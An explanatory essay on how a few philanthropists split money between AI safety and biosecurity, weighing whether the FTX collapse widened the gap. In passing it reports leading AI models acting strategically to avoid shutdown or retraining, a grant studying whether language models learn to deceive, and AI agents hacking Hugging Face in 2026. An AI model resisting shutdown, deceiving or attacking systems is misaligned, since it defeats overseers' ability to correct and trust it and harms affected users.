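# Funder concentration, the FTX collapse and the balance between AI safety and biosecurity

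## The two fields, their funders and the fall of FTX

AI safety and biosecurity are fields of research, policy and institution-building that aim to prevent catastrophes large enough to threaten civilisation. AI safety deals with advanced artificial intelligence, and biosecurity deals with pandemics, especially engineered ones. A small group of philanthropists has paid for much of the work in both fields. The largest grantmaker in each is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future Fund, a second large funder, operated for nine months in 2022. It gave away money from the owners of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and ended when FTX went bankrupt that November. Coefficient Giving now gives several times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity, and people who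 follow the two fields disagree about whether the fall of FTX contributed to this gap.

### Why the same donors pay for both

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other disaster that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future matter a great deal morally, perhaps more than their effects on people now alive. Longtermists have a special reason to worry about existential risks, because extinction would not only kill everyone alive but also prevent all later generations from existing. In 2022 Open Philanthropy called one of its two portfolios "Longtermism". Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger defined it in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* as work to raise the probability of a very long-lasting and positive future. The organisation now uses the term "global catastrophic risks" instead,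 which people can accept without holding any view about the far future.

In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview, Tuna said that some AI safety grants fund tests of what the most advanced systems can do, for instance in hacking or biological research. Others fund technical and policy safeguards, or training for people to work on the problem. In biosecurity, Coefficient Giving (2026) invited proposals for work that stops engineered threats from emerging or improves the response if prevention fails. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger lists the four parts of its biosecurity team's plan: protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings hardened against pathogens, detection that works without knowing in advance which pathogen to look for, and rapid medical countermeasures.

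Both fields do well on the criteria these donors apply to every cause. Coefficient Giving (2025) compares causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much additional money could achieve). In both AI and biotechnology, companies at the frontier benefit quickly from progress, while the risks are distant, uncertain and fall mostly on other people. Markets therefore underinvest in safety in both fields. The dangers also overlap, since AI could make it easier for a malicious group to build a novel biological weapon.

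AI safety and biosecurity compete for money because of their shared reasoning. Karnofsky explained in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that longtermist grants are compared by how much they raise the chance of a good long-run future, while global health grants are compared by their effect on health and wellbeing. An AI grant is therefore weighed against a biosecurity grant rather than against malaria nets.

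### How a fortune becomes a grant

Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, has no employees and relies on Open Philanthropy, which began in 2011 as a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Shortly before Open Philanthropy changed its name, the couple still funded most of its grants and covered its running costs, according to its *Governance*. Other donors supplied about 15% of the funds it raised or directed in 2024, as Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025). In 2025 they supplied over $200 million of about $1 billion.

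The couple also hold two of the four board seats at the company that employs the grantmakers. Tuna chairs the board, and the other two members are Berger and Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*.

The broadest decision is how to split the money between worldviews, which are sets of contestable beliefs that favour one kind of giving over another. In early 2018 Open Philanthropy sketched a system of separate pots, each with its own standard for judging grants. It expected to recommend at least half of all its capital for longtermist pots and around a tenth for "straightforward charity" such as GiveWell's picks, though the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision. Leadership then divides the longtermist share among AI, biosecurity and other focus areas. The AI-to-biosecurity ratio, meaning dollars for AI safety per dollar for biosecurity,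 depends heavily on this step.

Programme teams make most decisions below that level. Under a 2017 rule that Toner explains in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least 50% of a programme officer's grantmaking. Up to 40% more could go to grants that senior staff could imagine supporting if they knew more. The last 10% needed only basic checks for risks to Open Philanthropy itself.

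A grant starts with an investigation, in which a staff member typically spends one to three months developing a proposal with the potential grantee. Senior leadership then reads a write-up and usually decides within two weeks whether to give conditional approval. Good Ventures or another outside partner does the legal checks and gives formal approval. Once the money is paid, the investigator checks on progress about every six months. Open Philanthropy has counted more than 3,500 formal recommendations since its founding, and over 99.5% of them became grants, so the donors' legal right to refuse a grant has hardly mattered. The donors exert influence through the budgets and the choice of who leads the programmes.

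Staffing also affects how quickly funders can increase their grantmaking. Berger thought in 2025 that Open Philanthropy had been too slow to expand technical AI safety grants, and he attributed this partly to the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointing returns on earlier grants. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Emily Oehlsen, now the organisation's president, named staff time as the main limit on growth. She has also reduced the number of approvals required. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides its investigator, and a recent $10 million grant took twelve days from first conversation to approval.

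### Who decided in 2022, and who decides now

At the time of the FTX collapse, Karnofsky oversaw both AI and biosecurity at Open Philanthropy, along with the effort to recruit more people into work on long-run risks. He and Berger had been co-chief executives since June 2021, each reporting to the board. Berger oversaw global health, scientific research and farm animal welfare, and Tuna was president. Karnofsky later took a leave of absence and decided to work exclusively on AI. Open Philanthropy announced his return as Director of AI Strategy, with Berger as sole chief executive. Karnofsky left in April 2024.

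According to Coefficient Giving's *Emily Oehlsen*, Oehlsen took over biosecurity in mid-2024 and AI in March 2025, so one executive again oversees both fields. Berger remains chief executive and Tuna is chair. Under Oehlsen, Andrew Snyder-Beattie runs biosecurity and Claire Zabel leads a team that plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years. Coefficient Giving also hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, to oversee its work on US AI policy.

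Staff also influence funders. Tuna told her Stanford interviewer that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health, and that she did not fully feel her colleagues' urgency about AI. Years of AI progress and her trust in the staff closest to the subject changed her mind.

### The Future Fund

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, decided at 20 to "earn to give", or make as much money as possible in order to donate it. The idea comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and to which many of the people in this history belonged. In February 2022 his FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund to support projects that could improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Open Philanthropy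 had recommended a little over $400 million across all its causes, including global health, in 2021 and hoped to double that in 2022, which would still have been less than the Future Fund's upper figure.

The fund had a team of four at its launch. Nick Beckstead, previously of Open Philanthropy, was chief executive, and the others were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill. The first open round, which closed on 21 March, drew about 1,700 applications. A team this small had to spread the decisions around to handle sums of this size, and the fund described its first strategies as "highly decentralized". One was to give budgets to regrantors, people outside the staff who recommended grants.

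The list of interests included both AI and catastrophic biological risk, along with economic growth, better institutions and relations between great powers. When a reader asked whether the order of the list meant anything, the team said no and that they disagreed among themselves about priorities. But they described their interest in AI and biological risk as "more robust" than their interest in economic growth. The launch plans did not set a ratio between AI and biological risk.

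Bankman-Fried was the main donor, and Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made large contributions. All four owed their wealth to FTX and to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, so a failure of the business would leave them all unable to give at the same time.

A third funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. In each round, several recommenders evaluate the applicants separately, and the fund combines their judgements into a set of grants.

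### November 2022

FTX fell in nine days, and the criminal case took another sixteen months.

- **2 November 2022:** The news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda's balance sheet leaned heavily on FTT, a token that FTX itself had created.
- **6 November:** The head of the rival exchange Binance announced that it would sell its FTT. Customers rushed to take their money out of FTX.
- **8 November:** FTX stopped paying withdrawals. Binance offered to buy the company and backed out a day later.
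- **10 November:** The Future Fund's team resigned.
- **11 November:** FTX filed for bankruptcy and Bankman-Fried stepped down as its chief executive.
- **2 November 2023:** A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy.
- **28 March 2024:** The judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

*Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) dates the resignation to Thursday, 10 November. The bankruptcy institute ABI (2023), summarising a Reuters story, dates the announcement to a day later. Five people signed the letter, the original four and Avital Balwit. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that funded the grants. They also warned that the fund would probably fail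 to honour many of the grants it had committed.

Forbes had put Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion in the middle of 2022. By the time of the bankruptcy filing almost nothing remained.

Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune shrank but survived. At their height, the two fortunes together came to nearly $50 billion, which implies about $25 billion for Moskovitz and Tuna. Their available capital fell during 2022, a bad year for technology shares, but outsiders could not tell by how much. Forbes's estimate that November was about half of Bloomberg's. Moskovitz commented that Bloomberg's figure was close, apart from some $3 billion already in foundations. The couple's giving has since grown. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, and that most of the $7 billion it had given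 so far came from the couple.

Karnofsky stated in Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that none of the money Open Philanthropy directed was in FTX. The same grantees therefore faced two separate shocks within a year, as the FTX-backed funder vanished and a fall in the markets left Open Philanthropy with less to spend. Any account of how the FTX collapse affected AI safety or biosecurity has to separate its effects from those of the market fall.

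### The funding bar

Both shocks change what grantmakers call the bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. Suppose that ten projects cost $10 million each, and that the best would do 10 units of good, the next 9, and so on down to 1. Donors with a combined $80 million can fund the top eight, so the bar is 3. If they lose $30 million, they can fund only the top five, and the bar rises to 6. The projects worth 5, 4 and 3 units lose their funding even though they are as good as before.

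Suppose the main funder has $50 million, another funder has $30 million, and ten applicants seek money from them. If the second funder disappears, the main funder's bar rises even though its budget hasn't changed, because all ten applicants now depend on it alone.

The same arithmetic can shift the balance between fields. Suppose the projects worth 10, 9, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units are in AI safety, and those worth 7, 5, 3 and 1 are in biosecurity. A budget of $80 million funds five AI projects and three biosecurity projects, a ratio of about 1.7 to 1. A budget of $50 million funds four and one, so the ratio more than doubles even though nobody has changed their opinion of either field. If the biosecurity projects had ranked higher, the same cut would have favoured biosecurity. A funder that sets a separate budget for each field and cuts both by the same percentage leaves the ratio unchanged.

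Open Philanthropy's practice lay between ranking all grants together and fixing a budget for each cause area. Berger's 2026 letter describes a long habit of trying to equalise the return on the last dollar within cause areas and "sometimes across" them. For aims such as lowering the risk of bioterrorism, Coefficient Giving finds that formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants reveal little, so its staff mostly rank proposals by judgement.

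## Three accounts of why the balance moved towards AI

Grant totals alone cannot explain why AI safety received so much more than biosecurity. Some critics of the field think a few funders preferred AI and researchers moved to where the funding was. Another possibility is that FTX was unusually generous to biosecurity, so its collapse hurt that field more than AI safety. Coefficient Giving's own explanation is that rapid progress in AI strengthened the case for working on its risks.

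AI was ahead of biosecurity in funding before FTX's owners launched the Future Fund. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) added up the grants in Open Philanthropy's public database on 1 December 2021. The totals were $196 million for potential risks from AI, not all of it for existential risks, and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, a ratio of about 2 to 1. By Coefficient Giving's figures, the ratio had passed 5 to 1 by 2024, so a good explanation has to cover both the early lead and its later growth.

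### The judgement of a few funders

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at existential risk research centres in Oxford and Cambridge. They criticised the whole field and said little about how it should divide money between AI and biosecurity. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. This approach combines transhumanism (the view that it would be valuable for humans to become something more capable), total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, whoever has it) and a strong form of longtermism. People who hold all three beliefs expect enormous value from a technologically advanced future, and would count permanently failing to reach it as a catastrophe, even if humanity survived.

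Cremer and Kemp think that ranking hazards by whether they could kill everyone inflates the importance of AI. They argue that extensive evidence about climate change limits the extinction scenarios researchers can propose, whereas there is much less evidence about AI, so researchers cannot rule out speculative scenarios and rank AI higher. The rankings therefore partly reflect the preferences and imagination of the people who make them. One example is *The Precipice*, a 2020 book in which the philosopher Toby Ord names AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years. Ord relied on a survey of machine learning researchers, and Cremer and Kemp doubt that the survey is a good guide.

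Cremer and Kemp add that the field depends on a few rich people, many from the technology industry. Elon Musk gave $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute. Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, supported its $25 million AI safety programme. Jaan Tallinn co-founded Kemp's centre in Cambridge. Open Philanthropy gave over $14 million to Cremer's institute in Oxford and $55 million to establish the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. Cremer and Kemp see the techno-utopian outlook in Karnofsky's essays on the "most important century" and take this as a sign that the outlook appeals to funders too. The book version of *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) says that the approach serves the interests of elites who themselves contribute to existential risk.

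One of their footnotes does compare AI with biology. Scholars of existential risk often favour stopping dangerous biological research, such as gain-of-function experiments, which give pathogens new abilities, but they have been much less willing to stop AI research. Bans may be more feasible in biology, but Cremer and Kemp had seen no convincing argument for this. They suggest that the scholars want advanced AI, which is central to their hopes for the future, and have no similar attachment to gain-of-function work. If so, the field would tend to treat AI safety as an expensive research programme and part of biosecurity as a matter of stopping certain experiments.

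In January 2023 about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, anonymously published *Doing EA Better*, a forum post of more than 20,000 words that they had mostly written before FTX collapsed. *Doing EA Better* observed that Open Philanthropy's money for catastrophic risks went mainly to AI and engineered pandemics, and that both Open Philanthropy and the wider movement seemed to treat AI as "the main issue" by a wide margin. The post found these priorities suspiciously convenient for the donors, because AI is the threat most likely to interest people who made their fortunes in computing, and an existential catastrophe is one of the few things that could harm the very rich. It also found them convenient for the movement's members, because philosophers and computer scientists were paid to work on problems they already found exciting. The post allowed that this might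 be a coincidence and that the priorities might be right.

Their post also describes how the preferences of a few people could shape a field. Open Philanthropy had launched or enlarged almost all of the movement's organisations, and many of the smaller grantmakers drew on its money. People also moved between the funder and its grantees. In 2015 Luke Muehlhauser left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, to join Open Philanthropy. Less than two years later Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000, and its grants to the institute eventually totalled more than $14 million. About a tenth of Open Philanthropy's staff had worked at Cremer's institute in Oxford. The post accuses nobody of malpractice, but argues that applicants and grantmakers with the same background would tend to share blind spots.

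Decisions became more concentrated as the money grew. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reported that Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk grantmaking grew more than sevenfold from 2019 to 2022, while its programme staff doubled. The average staff member was therefore responsible for at least three and a half times as much money. Berger also wrote that Moskovitz and Tuna had become more involved, and that their views would now be reflected in some decisions that staff would recently have made alone.

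Fear of losing grants may keep researchers from challenging these priorities. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a forum post published with the paper, Cremer wrote that some scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Cremer did not know whether this fear was justified, but several funders replied in the comments that it was not. MacAskill offered to support in-depth criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, and another grantmaker said that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions. A third commenter wrote that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". *Doing EA Better* accepts that these assurances were sincere but argues that they are not enough, because researchers also notice which projects win grants and how few of those challenge the field's main beliefs.

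The best reply to this account is that several of the people with the most power over the money did not start out favouring AI. Berger joined to research global public health and, according to Smith, was "a bit skeptical" of the focus on newer issues such as AI risk. Tuna, too, was slow to share her colleagues' urgency about AI. Cremer and Kemp could answer that years among colleagues who worry about AI would change most people's minds, whether or not the worry was sound. But these changes of mind make it harder to explain the balance by what donors happened to find interesting.

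A taste for technology also favours biosecurity, since *Doing EA Better* itself lists high-tech solutions to pandemics among the ideas that suit Silicon Valley. The donors' backgrounds might explain why AI and biosecurity both did better than climate change, but they explain less about why AI pulled so far ahead of biosecurity. Money also doesn't always attract the people a funder wants. Berger reported in 2025 that Open Philanthropy had searched outside for a senior person with extensive technical AI safety experience and failed to hire one, so an existing staff member took over the programme.

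### The loss of FTX

The idea that the FTX collapse itself tilted the balance is an inference from the grant record. It depends on four premises:

- FTX-linked money favoured biosecurity more than other longtermist funding did.
- The loss was large compared with what biosecurity received from everyone else.
- The surviving donors leaned towards AI and did not fill the gap in biosecurity.
- The damage lasted, because organisations closed or stopped growing and people moved to other work.

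According to Berger, Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund eventually to give tens of billions of dollars to reducing catastrophic risks. When the fund disappeared, Open Philanthropy cut its estimate of future money for such work by more than half. Berger did not say how the loss divided between AI safety and biosecurity.

The damage may also last. Explaining the 2026 expansion for Coefficient Giving, Oehlsen wrote that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than the same money in two years. By the same reasoning, a field that missed two years of growth after 2022 would have had fewer organisations ready to use a large grant in 2025. An AI-leaning funder could then point to a shortage of good biosecurity proposals that the collapse had helped to cause.

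However, Open Philanthropy's view of diminishing returns suggests that its own grants should have moved the other way. Berger explained that it assumes returns are logarithmic where it lacks clear data. If a field receives *F* dollars in total, the good done is *w* × ln *F*, where *w* measures how much the funder thinks the field matters. One more dollar adds about *w*/*F*, so halving the money in a field doubles the value of the next dollar.

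A funder that cares twice as much about AI as about biosecurity does best when the next dollar is equally valuable in both fields, which happens when total funding for AI is twice the total for biosecurity. For example, such a funder might have $120 million, while a second donor gives $20 million to AI and $40 million to biosecurity.

| | Main funder, AI | Main funder, biosecurity | Main funder's ratio | Ratio of total funding |
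|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the second donor | $100 million | $20 million | 5 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| After the second donor leaves | $80 million | $40 million | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

When the second donor leaves, the main funder doubles its giving to biosecurity and cuts its giving to AI. Both fields shrink, but the balance between them stays the same. For the collapse to shift the balance, the surviving funders must not have adjusted in this way. They may have kept fixed budgets for each field, lacked the staff to take on new biosecurity grantees, or started to care more about AI at the same time. The last of these explanations is unrelated to FTX.

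The most serious objection to blaming the collapse is that AI already had twice as much of Open Philanthropy's money as biosecurity before the Future Fund made its first grant. The collapse can at most explain why the gap widened. FTX had also supported AI safety, so both fields lost a donor, and this gave Open Philanthropy a reason to spend more on both. Berger reported that an internal review, begun at the end of 2022, favoured giving more of any additional money to catastrophic risks rather than to global health, partly because the loss of the Future Fund had left better opportunities unfunded.

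### Arguments and events

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists did. In 2016 Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10% chance that transformative AI, which would change society as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. In 2025 Berger called that forecast "very prescient in hindsight". On this account, the funders had settled on AI years before FTX was founded, and they spent more as their early expectations came true.

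In March 2024 Berger used Open Philanthropy's three usual criteria to assess the surge of interest in AI. Risks from AI seemed more important because rapid progress had led Berger to expect larger effects on society, though some colleagues had already expected such progress and changed their minds less. The risks also seemed more tractable because governments were drafting laws, holding international meetings and founding AI safety institutes, and politicians would now consider a wider range of policies. The evidence on neglectedness was mixed. AI risk had become a common topic in the news, but Berger still saw little philanthropic money for it besides Open Philanthropy's own.

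A year later the reasons had changed. Politicians had become less interested in AI safety during 2024. California's governor vetoed a safety bill, and opponents of regulation organised a more effective lobby. But technical research had become more promising, because AI models were now capable enough for researchers to test predictions about dangerous behaviour and try out countermeasures. Berger saw early evidence that leading models sometimes acted strategically to avoid being turned off or retrained. Open Philanthropy responded with an open call for technical research proposals and set aside at least $40 million for it. The turn from disappointing policy work towards more promising technical work suggests that the staff were paying attention to events, although a funder with a fixed attachment to AI might also have increased its spending that year.

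Oehlsen gave two reasons for the expansion of 2026. The first was that many experts now thought transformative AI might arrive sooner than they had expected, possibly within a few years. Her own expectations had shifted the same way because of rapid progress in the models, the rise of AI agents that write software, the revenue growth of the leading AI companies and her own daily use of AI. She was unsure about these forecasts and thought most of the work was worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer. The second reason was that Coefficient Giving expected new donors to enter its fields and wanted organisations to be large enough to spend the donors' money well.

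Of Oehlsen's reasons, only the shorter timelines favour AI in particular. The prospect of new donors applied to all the work of Coefficient Giving, which was also greatly increasing its grants for global health and farm animals. Oehlsen does not give FTX as a reason. A single AI grant, to Geoffrey Irving's new alignment research organisation, Resolution, was for $160 million, while the whole biosecurity programme had committed a little over $150 million so far that year when Oehlsen wrote.

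Events in 2026 also gave some support to the funder's earlier choices. According to Smith, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research when a swarm of AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. Coefficient Giving helped to start Redwood, an AI safety laboratory, and still funds it.

Cremer and Kemp's argument suggests a strong reply, which is that Open Philanthropy helped to cause some of the events it gives as reasons. Berger says that its early grants raised awareness of AI risk and that its grantees contributed to the UK's AI Safety Summit and a US executive order. Another grantee, the Center for AI Safety, organised a widely reported statement in which leading researchers called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. If a funder pays people to draw attention to a problem, then finds the problem more tractable because governments have taken notice, its original judgement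 is still part of the explanation. The same money might have made biosecurity look more tractable too. However, Open Philanthropy did not cause the models' rapid progress, which matters more to its recent reasoning than politics does.

It is also unclear why better AI should favour AI safety over biosecurity. In early 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic said that their models were close to being able to help someone design a biological weapon. That would make protective equipment and early detection of outbreaks more valuable too. And if neglected problems deserve extra money, AI's new prominence should have somewhat strengthened the case for funding biosecurity.

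The timing also fits this account poorly. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants have grown nearly as fast as its AI grants since 2024, so Oehlsen's reasons for expanding in 2026 explain the AI programme's size better than its lead over biosecurity. The gap seems to have widened mostly before 2024. Progress in AI in 2022 and 2023 could have caused this, but FTX collapsed during the same period.

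### What each account predicts

The three accounts lead to different expectations about the record.

| | A few funders' judgement made the balance | The FTX collapse tilted it | Arguments and events moved the funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Which field lost more in 2022?** | Whichever field the Future Fund's staff and regrantors had preferred | Biosecurity, as a share of its total funding | Either field, with little effect on the later balance |
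| **Who replaced the money?** | Mainly Open Philanthropy, for projects that suited its existing priorities | Donors who rescued AI grantees more often than biosecurity grantees | Established and new donors, with more newcomers in AI as its risks became clearer |
| **When did the ratio change?** | When funders set new budgets or gave the decisions to different people | Suddenly, in late 2022 or 2023, and it stayed higher | In steps that follow progress in AI, with or without FTX |
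| **Did separate funders choose alike?** | Only where they share donors, staff or advisers | FTX gave relatively more to biosecurity than the survivors did | Yes, and they moved towards AI at about the same time |

ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so either event could explain a jump in the ratio during 2023. Grantees' later funding is more informative. If biosecurity projects lost their funding while AI projects of similar quality found new donors, the collapse probably mattered. Agreement between funders is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them know one another and rely on the same research. The judgment of a funder with its own donors and advisers would be better evidence.

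All three accounts can also be partly true. Berger named both the loss of the Future Fund and the progress of AI as reasons to spend more on catastrophic risks. Funders' early judgement may have given AI its first lead, and the collapse may then have weakened biosecurity just as the progress of AI was persuading the same funders to spend more. Their judgement also affects how they respond to events. After seeing the same AI model help with a dangerous experiment, one funder might pay for safer models and another for better respirators.

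## What FTX money paid for in each field

In its first four months, the Future Fund gave more money to biosecurity than to AI safety, whereas Open Philanthropy had given about twice as much to AI safety as to biosecurity. This supports the idea that biosecurity lost more when FTX collapsed. But Bankman-Fried and his colleagues also spent money in both fields outside the Future Fund. Their largest payment was an investment in the AI company Anthropic, and which field seems to have received more depends on whether that investment counts as AI safety funding.

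### The Future Fund's totals

Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

| Area | Awards | Total | Share of money | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million | 23% | $1.0 million |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20 million | 15% | $0.26 million |
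| Effective altruism | 61 | $34 million | 26% | $0.56 million |
| All other areas | 95 | $48 million | 36% | $0.51 million |

The fund gave about 67 cents to AI for every dollar it gave to biorisk. Its grant categories match the two fields only roughly. The biorisk category also covers recovery from other kinds of disaster, and some of the money in the effective altruism category paid for conferences and student groups that bring people into both fields.

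The average biorisk award was nearly four times as large as the average AI award, so a sudden loss of funding would affect the two fields differently. Many people in AI safety would need new funding at once, including students and independent researchers with little to fall back on. One researcher had received $37,500 for three months of work. Another donor could replace an award of that size cheaply, but might have to assess dozens of applicants. Biosecurity had fewer recipients, but a donor would need about $1 million for each.

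Across all areas, 41 awards of at least $500,000 made up $109 million of the total, while 119 awards below $50,000 came to $2 million. Smaller awards could still change careers. A regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and recommended $175,000 for Leach to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the money within 24 hours, in time for Leach to choose biosecurity over a job at a law firm.

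The fund had also promised or planned much more than it had awarded. By mid-June, regrantors had used only about $31 million of the more than $100 million set aside for them, and the fund expected to approve about $25 million more in other awards soon. Regrantors had so far given far more to AI than to biorisk, so spending the rest of their budgets might have narrowed the gap between the fields.

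The gap seems to have narrowed over the summer. Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a forum post that adds up grants from several funders, estimates that about $32 million had gone to AI safety by August. If both figures are right, AI received around $12 million of the $28 million that the fund added after its June accounts. Biosecurity would have stayed level with AI if it received $2 million of the remaining $16 million or so, but the fund's last full breakdown by area was its June update, so it is unclear whether it did.

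All these totals count awards, not all of which reached the recipients. The fund offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, but its trustees turned down the offer after checking the donor. Max Roser, its director, told Kahn that the organisation had received nothing.

### The largest awards

The fund published a list of many of its awards, with a short description of each. A surviving copy from July 2022, *ftx grants*, has 112 entries totaling about $91 million. It leaves out at least $40 million that the fund had awarded, including the one AI award that the fund's own staff had found, worth about $5 million. The list doesn't label awards by field, so the fields in this table are based on the descriptions.

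| Field | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | HelixNano | $10 million (investment) | Laboratory and first human trials of a vaccine against all variants of Covid-19 |
| Biosecurity | AVECRIS | $3.6 million (investment) | A genetic vaccine that many separate sites could produce |
| Biosecurity | Sherlock Biosciences | $2 million (investment) | Diagnostic tests, including paper tests that need no electricity |
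| Biosecurity | Khalil Lab, Boston University | $1.55 million | A cheap way to develop antibody treatments quickly |
| Biosecurity | SecureBio | $1.2 million | Staff to work on DNA screening, early warning and protective equipment |
| Biosecurity | Piezo Therapeutics | $1 million (investment) | A new way to deliver mRNA vaccines |
| AI safety | Ought | $5 million | Elicit, a research assistant that uses a language model |
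| AI safety | Cornell University | $1.5 million | Theoretical research on AI alignment by Lionel Levine and colleagues |
| AI safety | Federation of American Scientists | $1 million | Three years of work on AI policy and skilled immigration |
| AI safety | Anca Dragan, UC Berkeley | $800,000 | Algorithms that learn what people value |
| AI safety | Sergey Levine, UC Berkeley | $600,000 | Research on whether language models could learn to deceive and persuade |

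The June update by Beckstead and colleagues confirms the amounts for HelixNano, SecureBio, Ought, Cornell and the Federation of American Scientists.

HelixNano's $10 million was a third of the biorisk money, and without it the two fields would have received the same amount. The fund also bought a $200,000 stake in a venture making simple protective equipment, which brings its listed biosecurity investments to $16.8 million. If the fund counted all of these as biorisk, only about $13 million of its biorisk money was grants, compared with roughly $20 million for AI. The list shows no investments in AI safety projects. The unlisted awards could change both figures, but on this evidence the fund put more money into biosecurity than AI because of its stakes in vaccine and diagnostics companies.

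The research and policy groups that make up much of the biosecurity field received modest sums. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, got $400,000 for work on international cooperation against biological threats. 1Day Sooner, which campaigns for faster vaccine development, got $350,000. Michael Jacob of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, got $485,000 to research ways to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention.

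The Future Fund's team expected that the best projects its own staff had found, such as HelixNano, would mostly have received funding without FTX. The team was more pleased with the biosecurity projects from its open call, which included new protective materials and ways to sterilise surfaces. Biosecurity was the only area where the call had introduced the team to as many new projects as it had hoped. The smaller biosecurity grants may therefore have depended more on FTX than the largest investment did.

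### The investment in Anthropic

Anthropic trains large AI models and studies how to make them safe. In 2022, when it had around 40 employees, it announced its second large funding round, which raised $580 million. Bankman-Fried led the round. The other investors included Jaan Tallinn, as well as Ellison and Singh, who also funded the FTX Foundation. The company planned to build large-scale infrastructure for safety experiments on models that need a lot of computing power.

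*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, which summarises New York Times reporting, put FTX's part of the investment in Anthropic at $500 million. That was about 25 times what the Future Fund had given to AI by June and more than three times what it had awarded to all causes by September. FTX had given or promised over $530 million to more than 70 AI-related organisations, but those other than Anthropic shared only about $30 million. One of them, the AI safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center, received $1.25 million from the Future Fund.

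Adding $500 million of shares to $20 million of grants gives a misleading total. A donor gives up the money in a grant, but an investor receives part of a company and can sell it later. Suppose a philanthropist pays $100 million for shares and expects to sell them for the equivalent of $90 million today. Only the $10 million given up resembles a grant. If the shares are worth $100 million or more, the philanthropist has given up nothing, and an ordinary investor might have been willing to buy them instead.

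AI companies spend only part of their money on safety research. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the start-up Conjecture together spend $32 million a year on it, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate multiplies the size of each company's safety team by the average salary, then doubles the result to cover other costs. By this measure, a year of safety research at all four companies would have cost about 6% of what FTX invested in Anthropic. The estimate is probably low, because companies spend far more than nonprofits on computing.

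Losing an investor also hurts a company less than losing a donor hurts a nonprofit. Anthropic could seek more money from commercial investors, and had raised over $7 billion by January 2025. A nonprofit expecting a second year of grant money cannot turn to such investors. A grant also leaves the donor's estate nothing to sell, whereas FTX's estate had Anthropic shares. The Anthropic investment therefore shows how much FTX money went into AI, but not how much AI safety nonprofits stood to lose.

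Anyone who leaves out Anthropic because it was an investment should leave out HelixNano and the other biotech companies for the same reason.

### Pandemic politics

Much of the FTX-linked money for biosecurity went into politics. Sam Bankman-Fried's brother, Gabe, ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a nonprofit that lobbied the US government to do more to prevent pandemics. According to InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks advocacy groups, Sam created it in 2021 and was its principal funder. As a 501(c)(4) organisation, it could both lobby and take part in elections.

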